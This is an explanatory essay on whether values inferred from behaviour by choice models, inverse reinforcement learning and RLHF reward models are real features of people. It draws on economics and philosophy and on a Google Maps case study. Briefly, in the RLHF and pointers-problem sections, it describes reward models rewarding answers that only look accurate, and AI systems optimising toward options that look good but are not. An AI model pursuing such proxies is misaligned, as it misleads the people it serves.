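# Are the values that AI methods infer from behaviour real features of people or artefacts of the model?

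## How values are inferred from behaviour and what it would mean for them to be real

Value inference means estimating what people want, or what matters to them, from evidence such as their choices, ratings, conversations and questionnaire answers. Economists and psychologists did this for decades before computer scientists took it up. Navigation apps now use it to rank routes, and AI companies use it to train chatbots to give answers that people judge better. The result is always a set of numbers or labels attached to a person or a group. Nobody observes these directly, and statisticians call them latent variables because they are estimated from the observations they should explain.

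The dispute over inferred values is about whether they are properties of something in the world, as some latent variables are. Astronomers estimate the mass of an unseen planet from the wobble of its star, and the planet has that mass whether or not anyone calculates it. Other latent variables, like the 2.4 members of an average household, don't belong to any particular thing.

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, whatever that ranking consists of. A value is something a person treats as important across many situations, such as security or independence. A reward function, which economists call a utility function, is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, and researchers use it to represent what a person wants. Researchers cannot infer a reward function from behaviour alone. They also need a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how preferences lead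 to choices, and much of the argument depends on that assumption.

### From choices to numbers

The most common behavioural model is the softmax rule, which economists know as logit. Each option has a utility, and the probability that a person picks an option rises with its utility. For three options A, B and C:

P(A) = exp(u(A)/σ) / (exp(u(A)/σ) + exp(u(B)/σ) + exp(u(C)/σ))

Here u is utility and σ is the noise scale, which sets how erratic the choices are. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, works through the two extremes. With enormous noise every option becomes equally likely, and with none the person always takes the best one. When there are only two options the rule shrinks to a simpler form, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

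P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))/σ))

The gap between two utilities gives the chance that a person picks one option over the other, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

If someone chooses coffee over tea 75% of the time, the odds are three to one, so the formula gives a utility difference of σ times ln 3, where σ is the noise scale. The difference is about 1.10 if σ is 1 and 0.55 if σ is 0.5, and both fit the choices equally well. Bierlaire shows that choices determine only the ratio of utility to noise, so analysts usually set σ to 1 by convention. The zero point is also arbitrary, since adding 5 to both utilities doesn't change the predicted choices.

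Small changes to the behavioural model also change the inferred difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one option is far better. Under that assumption, the coffee drinker's 75% gives a difference of ln 3.5, or about 1.25.

A second person always drinks coffee at breakfast, in mid-morning and after lunch, and tea in the evening. If the four occasions come up equally often and nobody records the time of day, this person also chooses coffee 75% of the time, and the rule again returns 1.10. But this person is not erratic, since the chance of coffee is 100% on the first three occasions and 0% in the evening. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing detail hidden context,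 meaning anything that affects people's answers but does not appear in the data used to fit the model. Recording the time of day would distinguish the two drinkers, but no number of coffee-or-tea records would do so without it.

Researchers who use the same rule also disagree about what the noise is. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the economic and machine-learning traditions. Economists mostly suppose that people know what they want at each moment and that the apparent randomness comes from passing influences the observer cannot see. One family of machine-learning methods derives the rule by adding a bonus for variety to the reward, as if people liked to mix their choices. Another treats departures from the best option as mistakes. A further derivation attributes the noise to the effort of finding out about the options. For a one-off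 choice, all of these lead to the same formula, so even if it fitted perfectly, we could not tell whether the coffee drinker has shifting tastes, makes errors or finds reading the menu too much effort.

The formula's history has the same ambiguity. Train's chapter *Logit* (2009) traces it to the psychologist Duncan Luce, who derived it in 1959 from assumptions about choice probabilities, chiefly that the relative chances of choosing two options do not depend on the other options available. The economist Daniel McFadden completed a different account in 1974, which ties the formula to a particular distribution of unobserved utility. One can therefore use the same arithmetic either to summarise how often people choose things or to claim that hidden utilities produce the choices.

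### Three methods and their assumptions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates a reward function from a record of situations and the actions a person took in them, such as the turns a driver made at each junction. The researcher usually also needs an account of how actions change the situation and how heavily the person discounts the future. The standard assumption is that at every step the person weighs the immediate reward together with the rewards likely to follow, then chooses by something like the softmax rule. The algorithm starts with a guess at the reward function, computes the behaviour it would produce, and adjusts the guess until that behaviour matches the record as closely as possible. Usually many reward functions fit equally well, so the algorithm needs a further principle to pick one.

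Rawat and Rust point out that many versions of these methods also assume people's expectations about the world are correct, which they say may be dubious. A driver who wrongly thinks a bridge is closed will avoid it, and a method that assumes the driver's beliefs are accurate will infer that the driver dislikes the bridge.

When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000, they gave two reasons for wanting a reward function. It might help to model how humans and animals learn, and to build a machine that performs well. The first aim requires the reward function to correspond to something in the learner, while the second requires only a convenient summary of good behaviour. This is one reason why people in the field can mean different things by "recovering" a reward.

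Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from judgements instead of actions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preference data to train a reward model, and optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert says the preference stage is largely about style and about subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

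Developers infer people's preferences by training a reward model on comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a person's verdict on which is better. They adjust the model until those verdicts are as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. The trained model can then score any answer, including answers nobody has rated. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes this method as an ordinary binary logit, and adds that the scores approximate human preferences rather than a "ground-truth reward", which nobody observes. Christiano and colleagues used the method in early experiments to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. They described the learned reward as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments", which fits either reading of the formula.

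The raters were contractors who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. They typically answered in three to five seconds, and could prefer one clip, call the two equal or say they could not compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and excluded the "cannot compare" answers, so the fitted reward does not reflect cases where a rater had no ranking to give.

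Reward modelling also assumes that all the verdicts come from a single scoring function. Developers normally pool verdicts from many raters, so the rater's identity becomes hidden context. If one answer is preferred 75% of the time, there may be four raters, three who always favour it and one who never does. The fitted score difference of 1.10 describes none of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most feedback favours other content over information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, but the poorer students who depended on that information lose a great deal.

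A language model can also infer values directly from text, such as a conversation, a diary or an open-ended survey answer. It might return a list of values, a score on each of several scales or a prediction of what the writer would choose. For example, if somebody asks a chatbot how to turn down a promotion that would mean moving away from an ageing parent, the language model might return "family" and "loyalty". The behavioural model linking the person's values to their words then consists of the instructions, the list of permitted labels and whatever the language model has learned from other people's writing about how values show themselves in speech. This is harder to inspect than an explicit formula such as a softmax rule. The label "loyalty" may be a reasonable guess about people who write such messages but still be wrong about this person, who may have just wanted a polite excuse.

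### The Google Maps case

Route choice is one of the most favourable settings for inferring values, because people choose routes often, the options are fairly well mapped and the data are vast. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) fitted a reward function to 110 million trips. They aimed to recover travellers' "latent preferences" over factors such as traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Their largest reward model had 360 million parameters, most of which were separate adjustments for individual stretches of road.

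The baseline ranked routes by predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Its top route matched the driver's actual route exactly in 42.8% of cases. The fitted reward function raised this to 49.6%, a relative improvement of 15.9%, but about half of car journeys still differed from the predicted route. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the researchers could test only in nine metropolitan areas, the improvement was 24.1%.

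The 360 million numbers are not necessarily preferences. When the researchers looked at some of the largest road-by-road adjustments, they found errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly listed a stretch of road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the fitting procedure gave that stretch a large positive reward. In Spokane, it gave a large negative reward to a stretch that the map wrongly showed as drivable. Both adjustments improve the routes by compensating for map errors, but they appear in the output as things drivers want or avoid. Barnes and colleagues accept that their system will pick up some rewards that do not reflect users' "true latent preferences", which assumes that users have such preferences.

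The researchers also compared three algorithms that make different assumptions about how drivers think. The first assumes that drivers judge each turn by the best route onward from it, the second that they respond to all the routes onward, and the third that they consider everything up to some horizon and approximate beyond it. In the nine-city test with cars, the best models of each kind matched 49.9%, 50.1% and 50.3% of routes. The researchers suggest that the third may be closer to how people plan. They could be right, but a lead of 0.2 percentage points is weak evidence.

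The trips came from people who had navigation running, so some of the recorded "choices" may be decisions to do what the app suggested.

### Three questions and the evidence that bears on them

People who ask whether inferred values are real tend to combine three questions: whether there is anything in the person for the estimate to match, whether it can be identified from the data, and whether anyone should act on it if it can.

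Evidence that settles one of the three questions often leaves the others open. Bierlaire notes that the noise scale may exist even though choices cannot reveal it. Conversely, if enough people compare two answers on a subject about which they have no opinion, the Bradley-Terry formula will still return a utility difference with a small margin of error. A smoker's craving is real and drives purchases, and any shopping app could detect it, but a smoker who is trying to quit would not want the app to cater to it.

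The simplest evidence that a person has a real value for an estimate to match is stability over time. An estimate from March should agree with one from September unless something has happened to the person in between, and this matters more for a value such as security than for a taste in lunch. A similar test is whether the ranking stays the same when the wording changes. If swapping the order of two options or rephrasing a question reverses the ranking, it is doubtful that the answers reflect something already there. Raters do sometimes reverse their verdicts. However, an artefact can easily pass either test. For example, the estimate for the drinker with the fixed evening tea will be stable at 1.10 every month for years.

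Predicting behaviour in new situations is a harder test than fitting past behaviour. Two reward functions can fit the same past behaviour but give different predictions once circumstances change, so a correct forecast of the change is stronger evidence than a good fit. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which economists fitted a model of preferences to the control group alone and accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour. A summary of past habits has no obvious way to do that when the treatment is new. Still, successful prediction shows only that the model has captured something that carries over to the new situation, which in the Nottingham case was an open gate.

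Agreement with other measures helps to rule out such cases. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure, and one way to check it is to compare measures with different weaknesses. If a person's purchases, their description of themselves and their friends' descriptions of them all point to the same value, a flaw in any one method is less likely to explain the result. Agreement is weak evidence when the measures share an assumption, as when developers use the same formula to fit two reward models to the same raters' judgements.

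The hardest test for an inferred value is whether it helps cause a person's choices. If it does, changing the value should change the choices even when the options and the person's information stay the same. Researchers can vary prices and wording, but they cannot directly set how much someone cares about security, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

How much any of these tests should count depends on what a preference is, and there are four main views. Mentalism holds that preferences are real mental states that help to cause choices, so an estimate of them can be right or wrong. Behaviourism holds that preferences only redescribe patterns in choice, so a utility function that fits the choices well has nothing further to match. The dispositional view holds that preferences are tendencies or patterns in the whole person, real enough to support predictions about future choices, but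 without a separate inner state behind each one. The constructive view holds that people often form a preference when asked for it and that the wording or method of asking influences the result, so an estimate may reflect the question as much as the person.

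## The view that preferences are real mental states

Mentalism is close to what most people already think. If Franz leaves his office to buy a cappuccino, the ordinary explanation is that he wanted coffee and believed there was none in the office. The desire and the belief are both states of Franz, and together they caused him to leave. Mentalists hold that a utility function describes such states in a tidier form.

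According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists of the 1930s who wanted to stop measuring pleasure still thought of preferences as mental evaluations. Behaviourists tried to avoid any reference to mental states. Psychologists largely gave up that attempt after the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked it in 1959, but many economists still hold a behaviourist view of preferences.

### The comparison with electrons

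Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences with electrons. Physicists can't see an electron, only the trail of droplets it leaves in a cloud chamber, but they believe in electrons because their best theory of such trails needs them. Dietrich and List think we should believe in preferences for the same kind of reason.

Their main opponents are Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued in 2008 for a "mindless economics" concerned only with choices. Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Even if economists had only records of choices, their theories could still be about the preferences behind them. They also argue that something nobody can observe may still exist, and that what counts as observable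 changes as instruments improve.

The term "revealed preference" often covers two separate claims. The epistemological claim is that choices are the only evidence economists may use. The ontological claim is that a preference is nothing more than choices and the patterns in them. Only the ontological claim is behaviourist, and someone can accept the epistemological one without it. A developer who has only a log of clicks must rely on choices as evidence, but can still think the clicks are evidence of something in the user's mind.

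The positive argument has three premises. Almost every theory of economic decision-making contains something that functions as a preference, meaning a ranking that combines with beliefs to produce action. In any normal science, researchers provisionally accept the existence of whatever their best theories need, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. Finally, economics is a normal science. Economists should therefore provisionally accept that preferences are real. Dietrich and List say preferences count as mental because motivating a person's actions is the sort of role that mental states play.

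The argument is valid, but it supports only the general claim that people have preferences, and lends little support to any particular estimate of them. In the Google Maps case, it would be a reason to think that drivers prefer some routes to others, but not that the large reward attached to the road in Nottingham reflects a real preference. The map error there is the kind of independent doubt that the second premise allows for.

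Dietrich and List also refuse to identify the mind with the brain. They accept that physical facts determine all the others, but they deny that the best explanation must therefore be physical. Their example is a cat that turns up in the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. It is far easier to explain this by supposing that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen than by tracing the nerve signals from its nose to its legs. The first explanation also lets us predict that the cat will go to the living room if the smell of food moves there, whereas nobody would know how to rework the account of its nerve signals. So a mentalist need not expect to find a reward function written down in the brain, although brain recordings may still count as evidence.

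### The guest who takes the smaller apple

Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen to argue that it matters in practice whether preferences are real mental states. A dinner guest who would take the biggest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium. When only the medium and the small are left, the same guest takes the small.

No ranking of apples by size produces both choices, because the guest takes medium over small on one occasion and small over medium on the other. If an analyst fits the softmax rule to these choices anyway, the best fit makes the large apple's utility as low as possible, since the guest never takes it, and gives the other two equal utility, since the guest chooses each over the other once. The analyst would conclude that the guest strongly dislikes large apples and is indifferent between the other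 two. Both conclusions are wrong, because the guest likes big apples and leaves the largest one out of politeness.

Several better explanations fit the same choices. The guest may follow a rule against taking the largest item, want the host's approval, or have complicated preferences that depend on which other apples are on offer. A strict behaviourist would say that explanations that predict the same choices are the same explanation. Dietrich and List say these explanations attribute different processes to the guest, and that further evidence could distinguish them. We could ask the guest, or see whether the choice changes when the host leaves the room.

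### What Hausman means by a preference

Dietrich and List argue that preferences are real but say little about what they are like. The philosopher Daniel Hausman developed a more detailed answer in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism* (2012) and restated it in a later chapter, *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. He defines preferences as "total subjective comparative evaluations".

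Preferences are evaluations because they rank things as better or worse and move people to act accordingly. They are comparative because nobody can prefer one thing on its own. "Mary prefers to go dancing" is short for "Mary prefers dancing to something else." They are subjective in that they are states of the person, so other people have to infer them.

The word "total" departs most from ordinary speech. A total evaluation covers everything the person considers relevant to the choice. Most of us would say that Bonnie preferred to go out with her friends but stayed at home because she had promised to babysit. Hausman says that economists would describe her as preferring to stay at home, because of the promise. On this usage, obligations help to determine preferences instead of competing with them. Habits, whims and concern for other people also help to determine preferences. A parent choosing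 shoes for a seven-year-old is acting on a preference, though it has little to do with the parent's own comfort.

Hausman adds that preferences are open to rational criticism. Someone who likes strawberry ice cream better than coffee may change her mind after reading that the strawberry has caused an outbreak of E. coli.

The definition suits economists who want to predict what people will do, but it can mislead anyone who wants to use the inferred preferences to help them. An app that records Bonnie at home and infers that she preferred to be there is correct in Hausman's sense. If it then recommends more quiet evenings, it wrongly treats a preference about one evening, which involved a promise, as a general taste for staying in. Hausman's remedy is to describe the options in a way that includes everything that matters to the person, but an app with only Bonnie's location data cannot do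 that.

### The argument from belief

Hausman's best-known argument against defining preferences by choices is that the same choice can come from very different preferences, depending on what the person believes. At the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo would rather elope with Juliet than die, but he takes poison because he wrongly believes she is dead. Since she is alive, eloping with her is still possible, so defining preferences by choices would imply that he prefers death to eloping with her.

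Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, takes an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will probably be wrong about what Sam does next time.

The problem also occurs in serious research. Hausman mentions a 2011 study by Henderson and colleagues that used what Kenyan households would pay to protect their water sources to calculate what they would pay to protect their children from diarrhoea. The calculation depends on what the parents believe causes diarrhoea. If they don't connect it with the water, a low figure shows little about how much they care about protecting their children.

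Reward models have the same weakness. Suppose a rater wants accurate answers but picks a false one because it looks accurate. The choice results from a preference for accuracy and a mistaken belief. A model fitted only to raters' choices does not represent the belief separately, so it assigns the false answer a higher reward.

A behaviourist can reply that "preference" is a technical term in economics, and that in that sense Romeo does prefer death. Hausman agrees that economists may define their terms as they like if they then use them as defined, but he argues that they don't. For example, shares in private prisons rose sharply when Donald Trump was elected, because his opponent had proposed closing them. Economists explain the rise by investors' desire for higher returns and their beliefs about how the election would affect those returns. Thoma replies differently, by describing the options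 as the chooser sees them, but the economist then needs to know what the chooser believes.

Hausman describes how choices between gambles could, in principle, reveal both beliefs and preferences. On a scale where Marianne's utility is 0 for an apple and 1 for bread, her utility for a pineapple is 0.6 if she is indifferent between having it for certain and a 60% chance of bread with an apple otherwise. If she finds the pineapple exactly as good as getting bread if it rains tomorrow and an apple if it doesn't, she must think the chance of rain is 60%. But the method works only if her preferences are stable and satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. This simple version also assumes that she believes the 60% she was quoted. So choices can be evidence of preferences, but the argument from belief shows that any inference from them needs some assumption about the rest of the person's mind.

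### The argument from games

People also have preferences about things they never get to choose. They care who wins an election, though each person chooses only how to vote, and they care whether a hurricane hits Puerto Rico, which nobody chooses. Hausman argued in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) that such preferences are especially awkward for behaviourists in game theory, the study of situations where the result depends on what several people do.

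His later example is Mr Darcy's first proposal to Elizabeth Bennet in *Pride and Prejudice*. Darcy can propose or keep quiet, and if he proposes, Elizabeth can accept or refuse. The numbers below show how each person ranks the outcomes, with 3 as the best.

| Outcome | Darcy | Elizabeth |
|---|---|---|
| He doesn't propose | 2 | 2 |
| He proposes and she accepts | 3 | 1 |
| He proposes and she refuses | 1 | 3 |

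To predict what Darcy will do, we need to know that he would rather be accepted than refused, and how likely he thinks each is. Yet he never chooses between acceptance and refusal, because that choice is Elizabeth's. If people could have preferences only between options they choose between, we could not fill in the middle column or analyse the game.

Hausman points out that what someone would choose is a prediction, and is no easier to observe than a preference. It therefore doesn't help to reply that Darcy would choose to be accepted if it were up to him. Hausman's example is whether King Charles would keep the United States in NATO if he could decide. Even if the king had two buttons in front of him, we couldn't say which he would press without knowing what he thought each one did.

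Behaviourists had hoped to rely only on what they could observe, so I think they lose their main advantage once they turn to hypothetical choices.

The argument doesn't show what a preference is, though, because a standing tendency to choose acceptance would fit the middle column just as well as an inner evaluation would.

Economists often say that people chose something because they preferred it. Beck also argues that mentalists can take this literally, as a claim that a mental state caused the choice. If the preference were simply the choice, "I ordered the vegetarian dish because I prefer it" would mean that I ordered it because I ordered it.

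### What is real if nobody has the complete ranking?

Economists' standard assumptions about preferences are demanding. A person's ranking should be complete, so that for any two options they prefer one or are indifferent. It should be transitive, so that someone who prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries also prefers cherries to strawberries. And it should not change with the context. A complete ranking of even a thousand options covers 499,500 pairs. In Hausman's view, the options are whole states of the world, because whether he would rather have coffee or beer depends on the time of day, the weather and what he is eating.

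In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), Erik Angner objects to Hausman's account. He argues that if preferences are total evaluations that satisfy these assumptions, economists must believe that people form them by weighing a vast number of partial judgements. Cognitive science, he says, gives good reason to think that people don't do this. Angner concludes that economists neither have nor need an explicit definition of preference, although he regards Hausman's as a useful model of the theory.

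Hausman replies that he never thought people could carry out such a process. He treats complete rankings as an idealisation that works well enough when the options are few and the context is settled. A car buyer, for example, may well have a complete and transitive ranking of the four cars on their shortlist. He also says Angner has misread "total". A total ranking is the opposite of a partial one, such as a ranking by enjoyment alone, and it can still be hasty, ill-informed or based on a whim.

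This answers the charge that mentalists believe in superhuman deliberation. But if nobody has the complete ranking that the model assigns, we can fairly ask what the mentalist thinks is real. Dietrich and List would say that a model can simplify a real thing, as a physicist's model of a planet or a volcano does. That seems right for the car buyer, because the model roughly describes the buyer's actual shortlist.

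It is less convincing where the person has no ranking at all. A model that treats a planet as a perfect sphere is slightly wrong about a shape the planet does have, but someone who has never compared two options and has no view about them has no ranking for a model to approximate. The reward function that Christiano and colleagues fitted still scores, and so ranks, clips that their raters could not compare. The sensible position for a mentalist is that some rankings in a fitted model describe the person and others only fill gaps, and that the scores alone aren't enough to tell which are which.

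Some philosophers would count more of the gaps as real. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), Paul de Font-Reaulx represents a person's values as a function V, which gives each outcome the valuation the person would make if they encountered it. An AI system that learns from the person's behaviour forms its own version, V′. On this definition, people can value things they have never thought about, and de Font-Reaulx argues that an AI system has to predict these values because people care about much more than their actions can show. The definition is plausible for someone who has never heard of a particular famine but would be horrified by it. However, it makes V depend partly on how the person would react, so V can give an outcome a definite valuation only if the person would react in much the same way however they encountered it.

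### When the thing valued exists only in the person's picture of the world

A mentalist who has found a real preference still has to say what it is about. John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, calls this the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020) he imagines a perfectly rational person who picks the action a that maximises

E[u(X) | do(a)]

X stands for the things in the person's own picture of the world, such as trees, cars and other people. The function u measures how good each state of those things would be, do(a) means taking the action a, and E is an average over what the person thinks might happen. The things in X are latent variables for the person too, because the person infers them from what they see and hear.

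People care about what actually happens, not just what they believe is happening. Someone whose friend vanished ten years ago may want the friend to be living happily somewhere, and may never find out. But behaviour depends only on what a person believes, so it gives no direct evidence of what they want when they are mistaken. Suppose an AI system asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. They rank worlds low when mass graves appear in the news, but don't notice massacres that no reporter covered. The system may wrongly infer that people want massacres to go unreported.

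More data about how people judge wouldn't solve this. A follow-up post, also called *The Pointers Problem*, notes that even with a perfect model of human judgement, an AI system that searched for the options people rate highest would find options that look good to them but may not be good.

Wentworth considers someone who values the happiness of ghosts. For example, a woman might leave rice cakes at a shrine to keep her grandmother's ghost content. A system that has only her shopping records might wrongly infer that she values rice cakes, when she would switch to fruit if she came to believe the ghost preferred it. A better system might correctly infer that she values the ghost's contentment, but there is no ghost. If the system plans with her model of the world, it will make bad predictions, and if it plans with its own, her value has nothing to apply to. Wentworth stresses that designers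 can't avoid this by improving the AI's model of the world, because the mistake is in the human's model.

This doesn't refute mentalism, because her wish is as real as a child's fear of monsters and it explains what she buys. But her case shows that an inferred value can be accurate without giving an AI system a goal to pursue.

People deal with such discoveries fairly often, and a commenter on Wentworth's post suggests that the system should learn how they do it, and especially which ways they would endorse. The woman might decide that what mattered was honouring her grandmother's memory and carry on with the rice cakes, or she might decide that there was no longer any point. This approach seems right, but if nothing about her now settles which she would choose, there is no answer yet for the system to find.

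### A reward function as a hypothesis

For a mentalist, a fitted reward function is a hypothesis about someone's mind, and it can be false even when it predicts well. Beck illustrates this with another example adapted from Thoma. A woman drinks coffee on ordinary days, but tea on days with an important meeting, to keep her nerves down. If we observe her only on ordinary days, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea will fit every choice we have seen. It summarises those choices accurately, but it is wrong about how she decides, even before we see her choose tea.

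The utility function's zero point and scale are arbitrary, so, as Dietrich and List point out, most economists think it is meaningless to say that one option has twice the utility of another. A mentalist can agree and claim only that the person ranks the options in the order the function gives.

More records of the same kind are not enough to test such a hypothesis. Beck borrows a case from the philosopher Francesco Guala in which two neighbours, Tony and Vince, give nothing towards a Christmas fair. Tony would like the fair to happen but believes nobody else will contribute, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. A system that used only their donations would infer the same values for both. But Tony regrets that the fair won't take place, and a mentalist can treat that regret as evidence that he would contribute if he thought his neighbours would.

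## The view that preferences are summaries of choices

A strict behaviourist would instead say that Tony and Vince both prefer not to contribute, because both choose not to, and that Tony's regret matters only if it affects something he later chooses. This is an odd way to talk about neighbours, but it comes from a serious and mathematically exact research programme in economics.

The economist Paul Samuelson began the programme in 1938, when he set out to remove "the last vestiges of utility analysis" from the theory of what consumers buy. Most economists thought nobody could measure utility, so he wanted to base the theory on restrictions that anyone could check against people's choices. Beck describes how Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stronger restriction than Samuelson's gives exactly the same predictions about demand as utility theory. Beck also describes Sydney Afriat's 1967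 method for building a utility function from a finite list of purchases, which meant the programme could now construct the functions it was intended to remove.

### The axioms and a worked example

If someone buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, economists say that the first is revealed preferred to the second. Under Samuelson's weak axiom, a buyer who takes bundle A when a different bundle B is affordable never takes B when A is affordable. The axiom covers only pairs, so a buyer could satisfy it while taking A when B was affordable, B when C was, and C when A was. Houthakker's strong axiom rules out such loops. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) also rules them out, but allows a buyer to be indifferent between bundles.

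Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set out the formal version. Let xₜ be the bundle someone buys on occasion t and pₜ the prices that day, so that pₜ·xₜ is what they spend. Then

xₜ R xₛ if pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ

xₜ P xₛ if pₜ·xₜ > pₜ·xₛ

x R y means that the person bought bundle x when bundle y cost no more, and x P y means that they bought x when y cost strictly less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any chain x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ in which xₖ P x₁.

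Suppose a buyer wants rice and beans. On the first day, rice costs 2 a kilo and beans cost 1, and the buyer buys 4 kilos of rice and 1 of beans. On the second day, the prices are swapped, and the buyer buys 1 kilo of rice and 4 of beans.

| | Cost of 4 kg rice, 1 kg beans | Cost of 1 kg rice, 4 kg beans |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1: rice 2, beans 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Day 2: rice 1, beans 2 | 6 | 9 |

On the first day the buyer spent 9 on the basket with more rice, when the basket with more beans cost 6. The remaining 3 would have bought another kilo of each food. Someone who always prefers more would rather have that enlarged basket than the original one with more beans. Since the buyer chose the basket with more rice over the enlarged basket, it must rank strictly above the original basket with more beans. The same reasoning about the second day puts the basket with more beans strictly higher, so no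 stable utility function that always rises with quantity fits both purchases. The buyer's tastes may have changed overnight, or the buyer may treat a high price as a sign of quality, but we can't tell which from these two purchases alone.

If the purchases are swapped, the buyer takes more beans when beans are cheap and more rice when rice is cheap. The buyer spends 6 each day, and the other day's basket would have cost 9, so neither basket is revealed preferred to the other and GARP holds. One utility function that fits is √r + √b, where r and b are kilos of rice and beans. It gives both baskets a utility of 3, and every other basket the buyer could have afforded on either day has a lower utility.

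### One set of purchases, many utility functions

Afriat's theorem shows that a finite list of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits it. Concave means that the utility of a mixture of two baskets is at least the corresponding weighted average of their utilities.

The proof also gives a recipe. The analyst looks for a utility level uₜ for each purchase and a positive number λₜ, which represents what an extra unit of money was worth to the buyer at the time. For every pair of purchases they must satisfy

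uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

GARP guarantees that such numbers exist. A utility function that fits is then

U(x) = the smallest value, over all t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)

Each purchase puts a ceiling on how good any basket can be, and U takes the lowest ceiling.

For the swapped purchases, with both λs set to 1, the inequalities require only that the two utility levels differ by no more than 3. Within that limit, an analyst can make the levels equal or give either basket the higher one. The table shows three functions built this way and the purchase each predicts on a third day, when both foods cost 1 a kilo and the buyer has 5 to spend.

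| Utility function | Higher-ranked basket | Predicted purchase on day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| min(2r + b, r + 2b) | Neither | 2.5 kg rice, 2.5 kg beans |
| min(2r + b, r + 2b + 2) | More rice | 3.5 kg rice, 1.5 kg beans |
| min(2r + b + 2, r + 2b) | More beans | 1.5 kg rice, 3.5 kg beans |

All three fit the first two days perfectly. The buyer could never afford both baskets on the same day, so these purchases give no basis for ranking them, and any ranking in the fitted function comes from the analyst.

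The shape of the inferred utility function can also be an artefact. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, note that concavity has no testable implications here, because if any non-satiated utility function fits the purchases, a concave one does too. An analyst who fits a concave function could therefore attribute a liking for mixtures of goods to a buyer who has none.

Economists who work this way usually try to find all the preferences that fit, instead of picking one. They can also work out which new purchases would be consistent with the old ones. If our buyer spends the full 5 on the third day, GARP allows any amount of rice from 1 to 4 kilos. More purchases narrow the range, but according to Crawford and De Rock, the limits on the buyer's preferences meet only when the data on prices and quantities become completely dense, which never happens with real purchases.

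Even this approach needs an assumption about the buyer, such as "more is better". Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without one, any list of purchases could come from a buyer who was indifferent between all baskets.

### Gul and Pesendorfer's economics without psychology

The axioms are compatible with mentalism, since a mentalist can use them to draw conclusions about states of mind. Gul and Pesendorfer want economists to do without such conclusions. In passages quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), they start from economists' data, which show at best what someone wants or has chosen in a particular situation. Only choices can reveal how averse to risk a person is, and a doctor can't find this out by examining them.

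They then pose a dilemma for anyone who bases a new economic theory on evidence other than choices. Either the theory makes new predictions about behaviour, in which case economists can test it with choices, or it doesn't, in which case it adds nothing to economics. Suppose brain scans suggest that half-empty shelves make shoppers anxious. If a theory based on those scans predicts panic buying, economists can check it against sales figures, but if it predicts nothing about sales, someone who studies sales can ignore it.

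This is a sensible rule for a field with plenty of sales figures, but it doesn't show that preferences are only choices. Under the rule, brain scans might still suggest a prediction nobody would have thought of otherwise. The rule also depends on the choices needed for the test arriving in time, which they may not if people make the decision only once in their lives. *How mindless is standard economics really?* disputes their description of economics, arguing that standard theory already relies on evidence other than choices because part of its content can't be revealed by any general choice procedure.

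Behaviourists can also say that their view is safer because, if a preference just is a pattern of choice, nobody has to make a risky inference from the choice to a state of mind. Beck replies that this safety is worth little if the resulting preferences can't do what economists want from them, such as explaining choices or predicting new ones.

### Putting beliefs into the options

Hausman's point that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences is a serious difficulty for behaviourists. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of it. She allows mental states into the description of the options but not into the preference, which is still only a pattern of choice. As Beck reports her proposal, the description must fit what the person believes about the options and include any feature that would change the choice if the person believed it was present or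 absent. Sam, who mistook wasabi for avocado cream, therefore chose a spoonful of what he took to be avocado cream, and his choice gives us no reason to expect him to choose wasabi when he recognises it.

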